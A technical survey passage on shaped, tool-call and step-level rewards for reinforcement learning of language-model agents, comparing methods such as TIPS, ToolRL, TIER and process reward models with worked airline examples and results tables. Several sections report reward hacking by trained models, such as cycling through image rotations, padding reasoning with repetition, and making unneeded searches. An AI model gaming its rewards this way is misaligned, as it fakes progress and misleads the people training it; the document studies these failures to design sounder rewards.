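The added rewards can matter only if the trainer assigns credit turn by turn. Such a trainer usually credits each turn with the rewards from that turn onward. For a turn that starts in state s, the added rewards change that sum to the original sum minus the potential Φ(s). Suppose each milestone adds 0.1 to the potential. Then a success counts as 0.7 and a failure as −0.3 from a state with three milestones reached, compared with 1 and 0 from a state with none.

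Subtracting Φ(s) acts as a baseline. Φ(s) doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so the subtraction cancels out on average across the possible actions. It can still make the updates less noisy if the potential is close to the expected reward. In PPO, the value model already provides such a baseline. A perfect value model would learn to subtract Φ(s) from its estimates, and the advantages would stay the same. A potential can help PPO while the value model is still inaccurate.

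Crediting each turn only with its own change in potential is more dangerous, because later deductions are never counted against the turns that earned the reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studied such a reward. At each step, the agent predicted what it would observe next, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent received 0.1 times the change in score since the previous step. These rewards could total at most 0.1 over an attempt, compared with 10 for completing a household task in ALFWorld.

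All eleven runs that kept this reward under ordinary GRPO normalisation collapsed. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. The score wasn't a true potential, since it depended on the agent's own predictions and didn't return to zero at the end. But Wang traces the collapse mainly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels a small subtask weight when every attempt fails. The software compared each step's reward with those of up to 200 steps from the same group, and in failed groups the small prediction rewards caused most of the variation.

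Lowering the weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't help, and success ended at 0 or 1 percent at all three weights. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of training without the prediction reward, but no higher.

### The best policy and the speed of learning

The theorem says that potential-based rewards don't change which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy quickly, or at all within a given budget. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed why for methods that learn a value estimate for every action. A learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with its estimates set to the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess at the values, which can save time unless it is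 so poor that the learner has to unlearn it.

Even a perfect potential can fail to speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a grid of 25 by 25 squares, using the true value of each square as the potential. When the agent's initial value estimates were all 0 or 0.01, it learned quickly. When they were all −1 or all 1, it hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps. The estimates of −1 were too low, so it settled on the first poor actions it found, and the estimates of 1 were too high, so it had to try every action.

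The size of the potential also matters. In the airline table, the successful final turn gets −1.4 because the amount subtracted for the milestones is larger than the reward for completing the task. This doesn't change the best policy, but an agent early in training may learn to avoid finishing. Müller and Kudenko recommend keeping the potential below the reward for reaching the goal, which here means b < 0.25. They follow this advice in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), where they learn a potential for simulated robot tasks from a small model's comparisons of images. The goal reward is 1 and the potential stays below 0.9. The potential sped up learning even though some of the comparisons were wrong.

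Behboudian and colleagues showed that bad advice could lead an agent to a worse policy under an earlier method, which turned arbitrary advice into a potential that the agent learned during training. The method's developers believed that it left the best policy unchanged, but their proof contained an error. The original method sped up learning when the advice was good, but the version that Behboudian and colleagues corrected did not. They instead proposed biasing the agent's choice of actions towards the advice and gradually reducing that bias to zero.

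### Correcting the scores of reasoning steps

Many trainers get their subtask rewards from a process reward model, which scores each step of a model's reasoning. These scores usually don't have the form the theorem requires. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such scores would favour the wrong attempt and tests two corrections.

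Forbes and colleagues used the VersaPRM dataset of about 84,000 attempts at 5,750 questions. The dataset labels each line of reasoning 1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor, and records whether each attempt's final answer is correct. The researchers added the line labels to a reward for the correct answer, then checked which attempts had the highest total for their question. They counted a correct attempt without the highest total as a false negative and an incorrect attempt with it as a false positive.

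| Reward | Correct, at the top | Incorrect, below the top | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step scores | 7.4% | 44.6% | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| DELTA, an earlier correction | 51.6% | 34.2% | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| Either new correction | 52.2% | 47.8% | 0% | 0% |

About 30 percent of the attempts ranked top under the original scores had a wrong answer. An attempt with eight good lines and a wrong answer scores 8, while one with five good lines and a correct answer scores 6. The false negatives are less worrying than they seem from their number alone, because many may have lost only to another correct attempt with more good lines. In those cases the scores still reward length, but not wrong answers.

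One correction subtracts the attempt's mean step score from each of its steps:

$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}$$

If four lines have labels of 1, 1, −1 and 1, subtracting the mean of 0.5 gives corrected scores of 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5. The poor line still gets the lowest score, but the scores add up to zero, as they do in every attempt. The total reward therefore depends only on the final answer, and writing more good lines can't raise it. For the same reason, the corrected scores have no effect under GRPO with one advantage per attempt.

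The other correction, ADOPS, raises the step totals of correct attempts where necessary and caps those of incorrect ones, so that a correct attempt always scores higher. Incorrect attempts below the cap keep their differences, which could provide a signal when all attempts fail. However, ADOPS assumes that the model's actions fully determine what comes next, as they do when a model writes out its reasoning. An airline agent's actions don't, because customers and tools can respond in different ways. At b = 0.6, a successful attempt earns 3.4, so the cap would leave the cautious plan's 1.8 unchanged, and the cautious plan would still beat the bold plan's average of 1.72.

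Forbes and colleagues analysed existing attempts and didn't train a model. Their figures show that the original scores create an incentive to write plausible reasoning with a wrong answer, and that the corrections remove this incentive. The analysis didn't test how strongly a model would respond to the incentive, or whether it would learn faster with the corrected scores.

### A potential for search agents

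Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, did train language-model agents with differences in potential. The agents answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each search, a teacher model calculates how likely it would be to produce an accepted answer given everything in the conversation so far. The potential is the logarithm of that probability, and the reward for turn k is

$$\Delta_k = \alpha\,[\Phi(S_k) - \Phi(S_{k-1})]$$

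where S_k is the conversation after turn k and α is a weight. If a search raises the probability from 2 to 20 percent, the logarithm rises by 2.3, so with α = 0.1 the turn earns 0.23. A search that makes the right answer less likely gets a negative reward. The teacher is a frozen copy of the agent, which the trainer refreshes every 200 updates.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, TIPS beat PPO trained on the final answer alone, mostly on questions that require combining several facts. The figures are the percentage of answers that exactly match an accepted one:

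| Question set | PPO | TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (single fact) | 41.95 | 43.38 |
| TriviaQA (single fact) | 63.71 | 64.31 |
| HotpotQA (several facts) | 34.46 | 42.95 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (several facts) | 32.94 | 42.96 |
| MuSiQue (several facts) | 8.94 | 17.05 |
| Average of all seven sets | 37.28 | 41.71 |

GRPO averaged 28.54 percent, and its training accuracy collapsed after about 320 updates. Across five models, TIPS improved on PPO by 7 to 34 percent in relative terms. The teacher's scoring added about 12 percent to the computation.

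Xie and colleagues also tried other rewards for each turn. A fixed reward for every working search lowered the average to 29.49 percent, well below PPO with no added reward. A version of TIPS that rewarded each new high in the potential but did not penalize falls reached 35.20 percent. Neither method took back rewards already given, and both did worse than rewarding only the final answer.

These results are good evidence for rewarding changes in the likelihood of the right answer, but weaker evidence for the theorem. The paper's proof sets the final potential to zero, on the grounds that subtracting a constant can always achieve this. But the final probability differs between attempts, so no single constant works, and the paper's pseudocode takes plain differences with no final deduction. An agent therefore keeps some reward for searches that make the right answer likely, even if it then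 answers wrongly. Rewarding this may be useful, but it is an extra objective, and some of the improvement may come from it.

The choice of teacher also had a large effect. When Xie and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with one of two other models, the 7-billion-parameter agent's score fell to 30.0 percent with one and 29.0 percent with the other, both below PPO. If the theorem's conditions hold, a bad potential can't change the best policy, but it can still seriously harm a training run of limited length.

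Likelihood can also be a poor measure of progress. In one example from the paper, a search returned the correct answer, *Watchmen*, and still got a slightly negative reward. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) calls such measures potentially unreliable. After each search, its method has a second model write an answer from the evidence collected so far, scores that answer, and rewards the search agent for the change in score.

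### Why one-off bonuses carry no guarantee

Giving each bonus only once is a simple way to stop an agent from riding in circles. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this prevents repeated collection but can still change which attempts the agent prefers. For example, the cautious plan collects each of its three milestone bonuses only once, so the limit doesn't reduce its reward.

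A trainer can also create one-off bonuses by accident, even when using a potential. In the method of Hounwanou and colleagues, a language model splits a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress towards the current one. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as the airline agent finds the booking, and the next subgoal, finding a flight, starts at 0. The formula measures each step's change under a single subgoal, so the agent is rewarded for the rise to 1 but gets no penalty for the drop to 0 when the subgoal changes, and it keeps a bonus for every subgoal it completes. To make the terms cancel, the trainer would have to score the new state under the new subgoal.

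Rewards without a guarantee can still be useful. Wang, Tang and colleagues had a language model write reward functions, which could include one-off bonuses, for small agents in grid worlds. The model revised the functions after short test runs. In a task where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3 percent without added rewards to 97.6 percent with them. But in a simpler task, crossing a gap in a field of lava, success fell from 64.4 percent without added rewards to 38.2 percent with the model's first reward function, and recovered only to 54.4 percent after revisions.

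## Rewards for tool calls

To change a flight, the airline agent writes a tool call, which resembles a line of code and contains the tool's name, the booking reference, the new flight number and the date. A program can check much of this call as soon as the agent writes it, long before the attempt succeeds or fails. The table lists what a trainer can score. A tool's schema is a machine-readable description of the tool that lists its arguments and their types.

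| What the trainer scores | What the check requires | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool at all | A label or a judge model | Searching for the same flights twice |
| Format | A parser | A missing bracket |
| Choice of tool | A tool list to show that it exists, a reference call or judge to show that it is right | Cancelling the flight instead of changing it |
| Argument names | A schema | Writing "day" for "date" |
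| Argument values | A schema for the type, a reference call or judge for the value | The wrong flight number |
| Execution | A live or simulated tool | The flight is full |
| Use of the result | A reference answer or a judge model | Leaving out a fee that the tool returned |

Checking a tool call with a parser and a schema takes little compute, but it shows only that the call is well formed. A call that moves a customer to the wrong flight can pass both checks and run without an error.

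### Matching a reference call

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, had a reference call for every step of their training tasks, so they could give partial credit for each part of a call. Their reward adds a format score and a correctness score:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

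R_format is 1 if the output contains the required fields in the right order, and 0 otherwise. r_name is the number of tool names that appear in both the output and the reference, divided by the number of distinct names across the two, so it ranges from 0 to 1. r_param calculates the same ratio for the argument names of each reference call and adds up the results, so it ranges from 0 to the number of calls. r_value counts the arguments with exactly the right value. S_max is the highest possible sum of r_name, r_param and r_value, so R_correct ranges from −3 to 3. The total reward, R_format plus R_correct, ranges from −3 to 4.

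Suppose the reference call has three arguments (booking, flight and date), so S_max is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. If the agent picks the right tool but enters the wrong flight number, it gets 1 for the tool, 1 for the argument names and 2 for the values. R_correct is then 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8, and the total is 2.8. If the agent instead enters the right values but writes "day" for "date", two of four different argument names match and the date counts as missing. The sum is 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5, for a total of 2.2. The first call scores higher even though it puts the customer on the wrong plane, whereas the airline's software would probably reject the second call and the agent could try again.

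Qian and colleagues split 4,000 examples into single steps, gave the agent the correct history at each step, and trained it with GRPO. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use, from 41.97 to 58.38 percent. Training the model to imitate the same examples gave 36.53 percent. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the GRPO-trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.12 percent, and the smaller models stayed below 4 percent.

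To find out how much the partial credit mattered, they made the match progressively stricter. The figures are overall BFCL accuracy in percent:

| What earns credit | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly matching names, and each right value | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Exactly matching names, and each right value | 40.71 | 52.06 | 39.82 |
| Exact tool names, and calls whose arguments all match | 37.65 | 51.36 | 38.62 |
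| Only a complete match | 36.72 | 51.40 | 35.95 |

Partial credit helped two of the models a lot and the third only slightly. The 1.5B model made simple calls about equally well under the loosest and strictest versions of the reward (78 and 76 percent). But when no available tool fitted the request, it correctly made no call 56 percent of the time with partial credit and 12 percent without. For the Llama model, removing partial credit lowered accuracy on simple calls from 74 to 52 percent, while the rate of correctly making no call stayed at 62 percent.

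The next experiment changed the balance between the format and correctness scores. One variant reduced the correctness range to between −1 and 1. Another used that range for the first 30 training steps, then abruptly restored the full range and halved the format score. A third started with both scores between −2 and 2, then gradually narrowed format to between −1 and 1 and widened correctness to between −3 and 3.

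| Scaling | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, original | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Fixed, smaller correctness score | 39.47 | 51.76 | 42.47 |
| Abrupt change | 38.85 | 50.66 | 41.33 |
| Gradual change | 45.71 | 53.81 | 46.85 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that a gradual shift from the easier objective to the harder one helps learning, but the evidence is thin. Because GRPO's normalisation cancels the scale of the rewards, the balance between the two objectives matters only in groups where some attempts are well formatted and others aren't. The format score typically jumped within the first 30 steps, so the later part of a schedule has less effect. Each setting also has only one published result, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

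Adding a reward for longer reasoning lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy from 46.20 to 33.23 percent and the Qwen 3B model's from 52.98 to 48.89 percent, while the Llama model gained less than a percentage point.

### Shifting weight from format to reasoning

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, although the score of a tool call depends directly on only a few of them, such as the tool name and the arguments. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ResT*, kept a matching reward much like ToolRL's and instead changed how strongly each token counts in the update. They divide the output into format marks, tool names, arguments and reasoning, and give each region a weight that depends on training progress ν, which runs from 0 to 1:

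$$w_{\text{format}}(\nu) = \max(w_{\min},\, w_{\text{format}} - \alpha_f\,\nu), \qquad w_{\text{reasoning}}(\nu) = \min(w_{\max},\, w_{\text{reasoning}} + \alpha_r\,\nu)$$

The weight on arguments rises the same way, and tool names keep a high weight throughout. Dividing by the average weight keeps the overall update size steady.

Tokens start with a higher weight where the model's entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) is lower. Lin and colleagues derive an upper limit on the noise each token adds to the update, and this limit grows with entropy. Reasoning can continue in many ways, so its tokens are noisy and start with a low weight. For example, if an output has 20 format and tool-call tokens with weight 2 and 80 reasoning tokens with weight 0.5, each group has half of the total weight. If the weights later become equal, reasoning has 80 percent.

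On API-Bank, a test of tool use in dialogues, Qwen3-8B scored 70.69 percent when the reward weights changed during training and 65.83 percent when they stayed constant, a difference of 4.86 points. The gain was 3.85 points for a 1.7B model and 0.84 points for a 4B model. Most of the 8B model's gain came from the hardest level, where it solved about 22 more of the 131 tasks.

Another ablation makes gains of this size harder to trust. ResT also shrinks the reward as training proceeds, and the published formula multiplies the format and correctness scores by the same factor. GRPO's normalisation cancels a common factor, so removing it should change almost nothing, but the 8B model scored 6.54 points lower without it. Either the published formula is incomplete, or scores can differ by several points between runs by chance.

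ResT's largest reported advantage over GRPO is 8.76 points, for the 4B model on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. GRPO lowered that model's accuracy from 48.00 to 41.62 percent, while ResT raised it to 50.38 percent, a gain of only 2.38 points over the untrained model.

### Scoring from schemas and execution

A reference trajectory shows one way to do a task. If the airline agent checks the fare rules at a point where the reference has a flight search, a matching reward marks down a perfectly good step. Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, avoid this by scoring the whole sequence of calls from the tools' schemas and from what happens when a program runs them:

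$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{schema}} + R_{\text{exec}} + R_{\text{answer}}$$

Valid format earns 1 point. The schema score is worth up to 3 points: 1 if every tool exists, up to 1 for argument names and up to 1 for argument types, with 0.25 off for each mismatch. If the model invents a tool name, the schema score is 0. Execution earns 1 point only if every call runs, because later calls often depend on earlier ones. A correct final answer earns 5 points. The trainer then scales the total, which is at most 10, to a value between 0 and 1.

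The call with the wrong flight number would earn 1 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 5, or 0.5 after scaling. The schema specifies only the flight number's type, so only the final check catches the mistake. TIER therefore still needs a reference answer for each task, though not a reference trajectory. Kulkarni and colleagues assigned half of the total reward to the answer because at lower weights the model converged on valid calls that led to wrong answers.

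They trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards on tasks that need up to six dependent calls, and tested it on tools it hadn't seen in training. The figures are percentages of tasks solved. The overall figure includes tasks that no available tool can solve.

| Method | Overall | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls | 5 calls | 6 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and final answer only | 66.15 | 94.38 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
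| ToolRL reward | 67.49 | 90.00 | 14.74 | 17.33 | 24.44 | 0 | 0 |
| TIER reward | 98.57 | 99.38 | 97.89 | 100 | 93.33 | 90.00 | 90.00 |
| No training, three examples in the prompt | 79.56 | 85.25 | 72.12 | 59.55 | 69.57 | 57.50 | 50.25 |

The 90 percent figures are based on only about 20 of the 766 test tasks, the ones that need five or six calls (a count inferred from the percentages). The advantage on tasks with two to four calls is just as large and better supported.

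Kulkarni and colleagues attribute ToolRL's poor results to its penalties for valid alternatives. Those penalties can't easily explain its 14.74 percent result on two-call tasks, where one call usually has to come before the other. Their ToolRL-trained model also behaved very differently from the original ToolRL models. On BFCL, it correctly refrained from calling a tool in 0.81 percent of cases where no tool fitted, compared with 76.68 percent for the 7B model that Qian and colleagues trained. Differences in training data or implementation may account for part of the gap.

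The benefit was also smaller on other tests. Overall BFCL accuracy was 64.31 percent before training, 66.30 with the reward for format and final answer, and 68.92 with TIER. On NestFUL, a test of nested calls, TIER reached 68.4 percent, compared with 47.6 for the ToolRL reward.

No single component explains TIER's success. Overall accuracy on the six-call benchmark was 71.28 percent without the execution score and 63.58 percent without the schema score. In the latter case, the model sent most requests to a few "safe" tools that ran reliably, and it answered wrongly. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that the schema score prevents this by helping the model tell tools apart. That explanation is incomplete, because a correctly formed call to an irrelevant tool also earns full schema points.

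Execution scores require tools that an agent can safely run thousands of times. For the airline, this means a simulated copy of the booking system, because calls to the real one would change customers' bookings. Kulkarni and colleagues list this requirement among their method's limits, along with the delays, noisy results and costs that real tools have and their simulated ones don't.

### A learned judge of each call

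If the airline agent searches for the same flights twice, both searches are well formed and run. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, trained a judge that can give the second one a lower score. They had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, answer questions with a search tool and then label every call it had made. A call got 1 for necessity if it helped with the task and 1 for quality if its arguments were sensible. The label was the product of the two scores, so an unnecessary search got 0 even if its arguments were sensible.

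A 3-billion-parameter model then learned to predict these labels from 10,000 attempts. In a sample of 100 attempts, human annotators judged the labels 89 percent accurate for both necessity and quality.

During training, the last token of each call receives the judge's score for that call, multiplied by 0.05 with PPO or 0.01 with GRPO. The task reward goes to the end of the answer. Ma and colleagues compared this with the task reward alone in eight settings: search questions and mathematics with Python, two model sizes for each, and both training methods. Average accuracy rose in all eight, by 1.2 to 2.2 points. The judge made each training step about 9 percent longer. In a separate test with tools for tasks such as booking travel and managing a library, the score rose from 39.71 to 43.28.

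Small changes to the method removed the benefit of the judge's reward. For a 3B search agent trained with PPO, accuracy was 32.75 percent with the task reward alone, and adding the judge's reward raised it to 34.93 percent. When the judge's reward had a weight of 0.3, accuracy fell to 30.56 percent. When the judge scored only quality, the agent made 3.96 searches per question instead of 2.75, and accuracy fell to 31.07 percent. The agent could earn more reward by making more well-phrased searches, whether or not it needed the results.

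When GRPO normalised all the calls in a group together, the opposite problem appeared and the agent called the tool less. Errors build up during an attempt, so later calls tend to score lower, and an agent that makes many calls gets more negative advantages. Ma and colleagues fixed this by comparing first calls only with other first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. Accuracy was 42.47 percent with this method and 41.18 percent with group-wide normalisation.

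A trainer can also limit when a learned score counts. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) rewards the quality of a trajectory only if the format and the answer are right.

### Rewards for required and helpful tools

Sometimes the trainer knows in advance which tools a task requires. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, trained an agent that answers questions about images by writing code to rotate, flip or crop them. Each training task came with a list of required tools. An upside-down photograph, for instance, requires a 180-degree rotation. The reward is

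$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \beta_1 \sum_t R_{\text{strategy}}(a_t) - \beta_2 P_{\text{cost}}$$

where the strategy reward covers tool use and the last term subtracts penalties. If a task requires N tools, the agent gets 1/N the first time it uses each one correctly. For cropping, the reward depends on how well the crop overlaps the relevant part of the image, and only an improvement on the best crop so far counts. There is a further bonus for using exactly the required tools in the right order.

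The agent can also earn a bonus for helpful tools that aren't on the list, such as one that increases contrast. To decide whether a tool helped, the trainer compares eight attempts at the same task. If three of the five attempts with an extra tool succeed and none of the three without it do, the successful attempts that used the tool earn a bonus of 0.6, the difference in success rates. The bonus applies only if at most one attempt without the tool succeeded, so the agent doesn't learn to use extra tools on tasks it can do without them.

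The required-tool rewards add up to as much as the reward for a right answer, and the agent learned to exploit them. It tried rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn, which guaranteed that one would earn the reward. It also kept adjusting a crop after finding the answer, to gain a little more overlap. In one example, the agent turned the image upright on its first try, then kept rotating it, spoiled the image and got the answer wrong.

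Guo and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for each of three agent behaviors: taking at least two more tool turns than the task requires, basing a right answer on a crop that almost entirely misses the relevant area, and rotating or flipping an image that needs no tools.

| Training of the 7B model | Several tools (MVToolBench) | Cropping (V\*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 74.6 |
| Worked examples only | 26.6 | 71.7 |
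| Worked examples, then full reward | 60.1 | 83.7 |
| The same without strategy rewards | 50.7 | 78.5 |
| The same without penalties | 55.9 | 71.2 |

The strategy rewards helped on tasks that need several tools, even without penalties. But on cropping tasks, the agent with strategy rewards and no penalties did worse than both the agent without strategy rewards and the untrained model.

### Collapse in multi-step training

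Some training runs fail because the agent stops producing usable tool calls. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in two small models trained on 300 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. The reward was 1 if both the final state and the calls matched the reference, and 0 otherwise.

The trouble starts when training makes control tokens too probable. These are the special markers that open a tool call or end the agent's turn. Stray markers first appear in ordinary replies, and then the agent opens a tool call and ends its turn without writing anything in between. This reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 3.5 percent to zero.

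The collapsed model could no longer write calls in the format used in training, but it largely kept the ability to choose the right calls. Hao and colleagues also tested the model on two versions of another benchmark, ACEBench. With the training format, it scored 0, compared with 31.6 percent for the untrained model. With ACEBench's own format, it scored 24.75 percent, close to the untrained model's 26.00 percent.

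They then tried several ways of adding correct examples. The figures are average accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, in percent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 12.50 |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 1.50 |
| Supervised training alone | 16.75 | 20.00 |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 |
| GRPO with a correct solution in each group | 1.50 | 0 |
| GRPO with hints in some attempts | 0 | 0.75 |
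| GRPO alternating with supervised training on failed tasks | 20.00 | 23.25 |
| The same, with written analyses of attempts | 25.75 | 19.50 |

Only alternating between GRPO and imitation prevented collapse in both models. After a period of GRPO, the trainer collects the tasks on which every attempt failed, trains the model to imitate their correct solutions, and then returns to GRPO. This lets the model learn from tasks that give GRPO no training signal. In the last version, a stronger model also writes an analysis of the agent's attempts, and the agent learns to reproduce it.

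Adding correct solutions or hints during GRPO itself didn't work. Hao and colleagues suspect that the model's outputs shifted too quickly when it learned from text it hadn't produced under normal conditions. They attribute the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B after supervised training to an empty reasoning block that appeared in the GRPO prompts but not in the supervised examples.

Supervised training accounts for much of the improvement. The best alternating method scored 9 points higher than supervised training alone for one model and about 3 points higher for the other. It also made the 1.5B model worse at unfamiliar tasks. On ACEBench, the two alternating methods scored 21.6 and 25.8 percent in the familiar format and 8.75 and 12.0 percent in the new one, all below the untrained model's scores.

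Hao and colleagues argue that a single reward number can't control the output's structure well enough, but they didn't test a separate reward for format. Qian and colleagues included a format reward when they trained the same Qwen2.5-1.5B model with GRPO, without supervised training first. Its overall BFCL accuracy rose from 19.41 to 46.20 percent. They also gave partial credit and trained on single steps instead of whole interactions, so it's unclear which difference prevented the collapse. Their model still scored only 2.25 percent on BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

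## Rewards for steps of reasoning

Before the airline agent writes a tool call, it may write several paragraphs working out which fare rule applies and how much the customer owes. A parser can't check whether that reasoning is sound, so trainers who want to reward it usually score each step with a process reward model. Most of the research is on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and each line of working can count as a step.

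### Where step scores come from

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step of a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They trained a process reward model to predict these labels.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human labelers with trial runs. From each step of a solution, a language model finished the problem eight times, and a program checked the answers. A step's soft score is the share of these attempts that reach the right answer, and its hard score is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Either way, a step counts as good if the model can still succeed from there, even if the step contains an error.

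Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step's score should be the change in the chance of success rather than the chance itself. Suppose the airline agent is working out what a customer owes and starts with a 0.2 chance of getting the total right.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards (value) | Change (progress) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the request | 0.2 | 0 |
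| 2. Finds the fare rule that applies | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 3. Repeats the rule in other words | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4. Subtracts the change fee instead of adding it | 0.1 | −0.4 |

If the trainer rewards value, the repetition in step 3 gets as much reward as the discovery in step 2, and even the mistake in step 4 gets a little. Rewarding progress instead gives a positive reward only to step 2 and penalizes only step 4. A human labeller would probably mark the first three steps as positive and the last as negative, which identifies the mistake but doesn't single out step 2 as the step that mattered.

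Hard labels make the mistake in step 4 look better than it is. The step gets a label of 1 if at least one of eight continuations from it succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent. Wang and colleagues still trained on hard labels because these labels suit standard language-model software. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that labels from continuations are often worse than human labels.

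Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, which they call the prover. If the agent were its own prover, the updates would be the same as with the final reward alone, because standard methods already estimate that progress. A very strong prover doesn't help either, since it can recover from almost any mistake. One way to strengthen a prover is to give it K tries and count a success if any of them is right, which changes its chance of success from p to 1 − (1 − p)^K. In the example, step 2 is worth +0.35 with K = 4 but +0.0008 with K = 32, and the penalty for the mistake shrinks from 0.59 to 0.03. At the other extreme, a prover that never succeeds gives every step a score of zero.

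### Picking answers and training models

Lightman and colleagues used their scorer to choose among finished solutions. A fixed model wrote many solutions to each problem, the scorer estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the solution with the highest product of these probabilities became the answer. This method solved 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, it solved 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for a scorer trained only on final answers and 61.3 percent for a majority vote. The two scorers were trained on different data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where both kinds of scorer were trained on the same solutions.

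These results don't show that step scores work as a training reward, because the researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning. When a scorer only picks among solutions from a fixed model, a wrong score matters only if it lifts a bad solution to the top. In training, the model changes to earn higher scores, so it drifts towards whatever the scorer overrates and may learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing.

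In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) observed this drift when they combined step scores into one reward per solution. The scores rose during training while accuracy stayed flat. The scores matched the correctness of the answers reasonably well on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, but much less on a harder set, where many correct solutions scored low.

Early gains from training with step rewards were modest. In *Math-Shepherd*, a score at every step raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on school word problems and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on competition problems. A learned score for the whole solution raised it to 81.8 and 31.3 percent, so scoring the steps added about two points on each set. Wang and colleagues didn't compare either method with training on rewards from a program that checks the answers, which are now the usual rewards in mathematics.

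Setlur and colleagues reported a larger gain. For models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding progress rewards to the outcome reward improved accuracy by more than 7 percent, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. The best prover for both was the original 2-billion-parameter model, which the models in training soon surpassed.

Their method rewards each step for its own progress, in addition to the chance of eventual success. Step 2 in the example therefore keeps its +0.3 even though the agent makes a mistake later. If the trainer also counted all later changes, they would cancel, as in potential-based shaping. Leaving them out provides the extra signal but gives up the guarantee about the best policy. Rewarding value instead of progress worked worse. With a strong prover, the chance of success is high after almost any step, and models rewarded for this value learned only to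 rephrase the question.

The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned from checks of its final answers, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) recounts this and cites the DeepSeek-R1 report on the central problem, reward hacking. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), trainers must also decide what counts as a step, obtain reliable labels and spend compute running the scorer. The survey concludes that process reward models are often better than outcome scorers for picking answers, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes do better.

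### Why adding up step scores rewards length

The four values in the fare example add up to 1.3. If the agent repeats the rule ten more times before making its mistake, each repetition adds 0.5 and the total rises to 6.3, while the total progress stays at −0.1. Summing the values therefore rewards repetition, and Forbes and colleagues found the same incentive in the VersaPRM labels. Training can also produce this behaviour. In a small test on 45 questions, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reported that models trained only on step rewards wrote the wordiest solutions, with a length deviation of 6.49, compared with 3.64 for models trained only on the final reward.

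Cheng and colleagues blame the usual rule for assigning credit, which gives each step the sum of all the scores from that step onward. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get zero. Suppose a scorer gives four steps the scores in the first column:

| Step score | Credit as a sum | Credit as a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
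| +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

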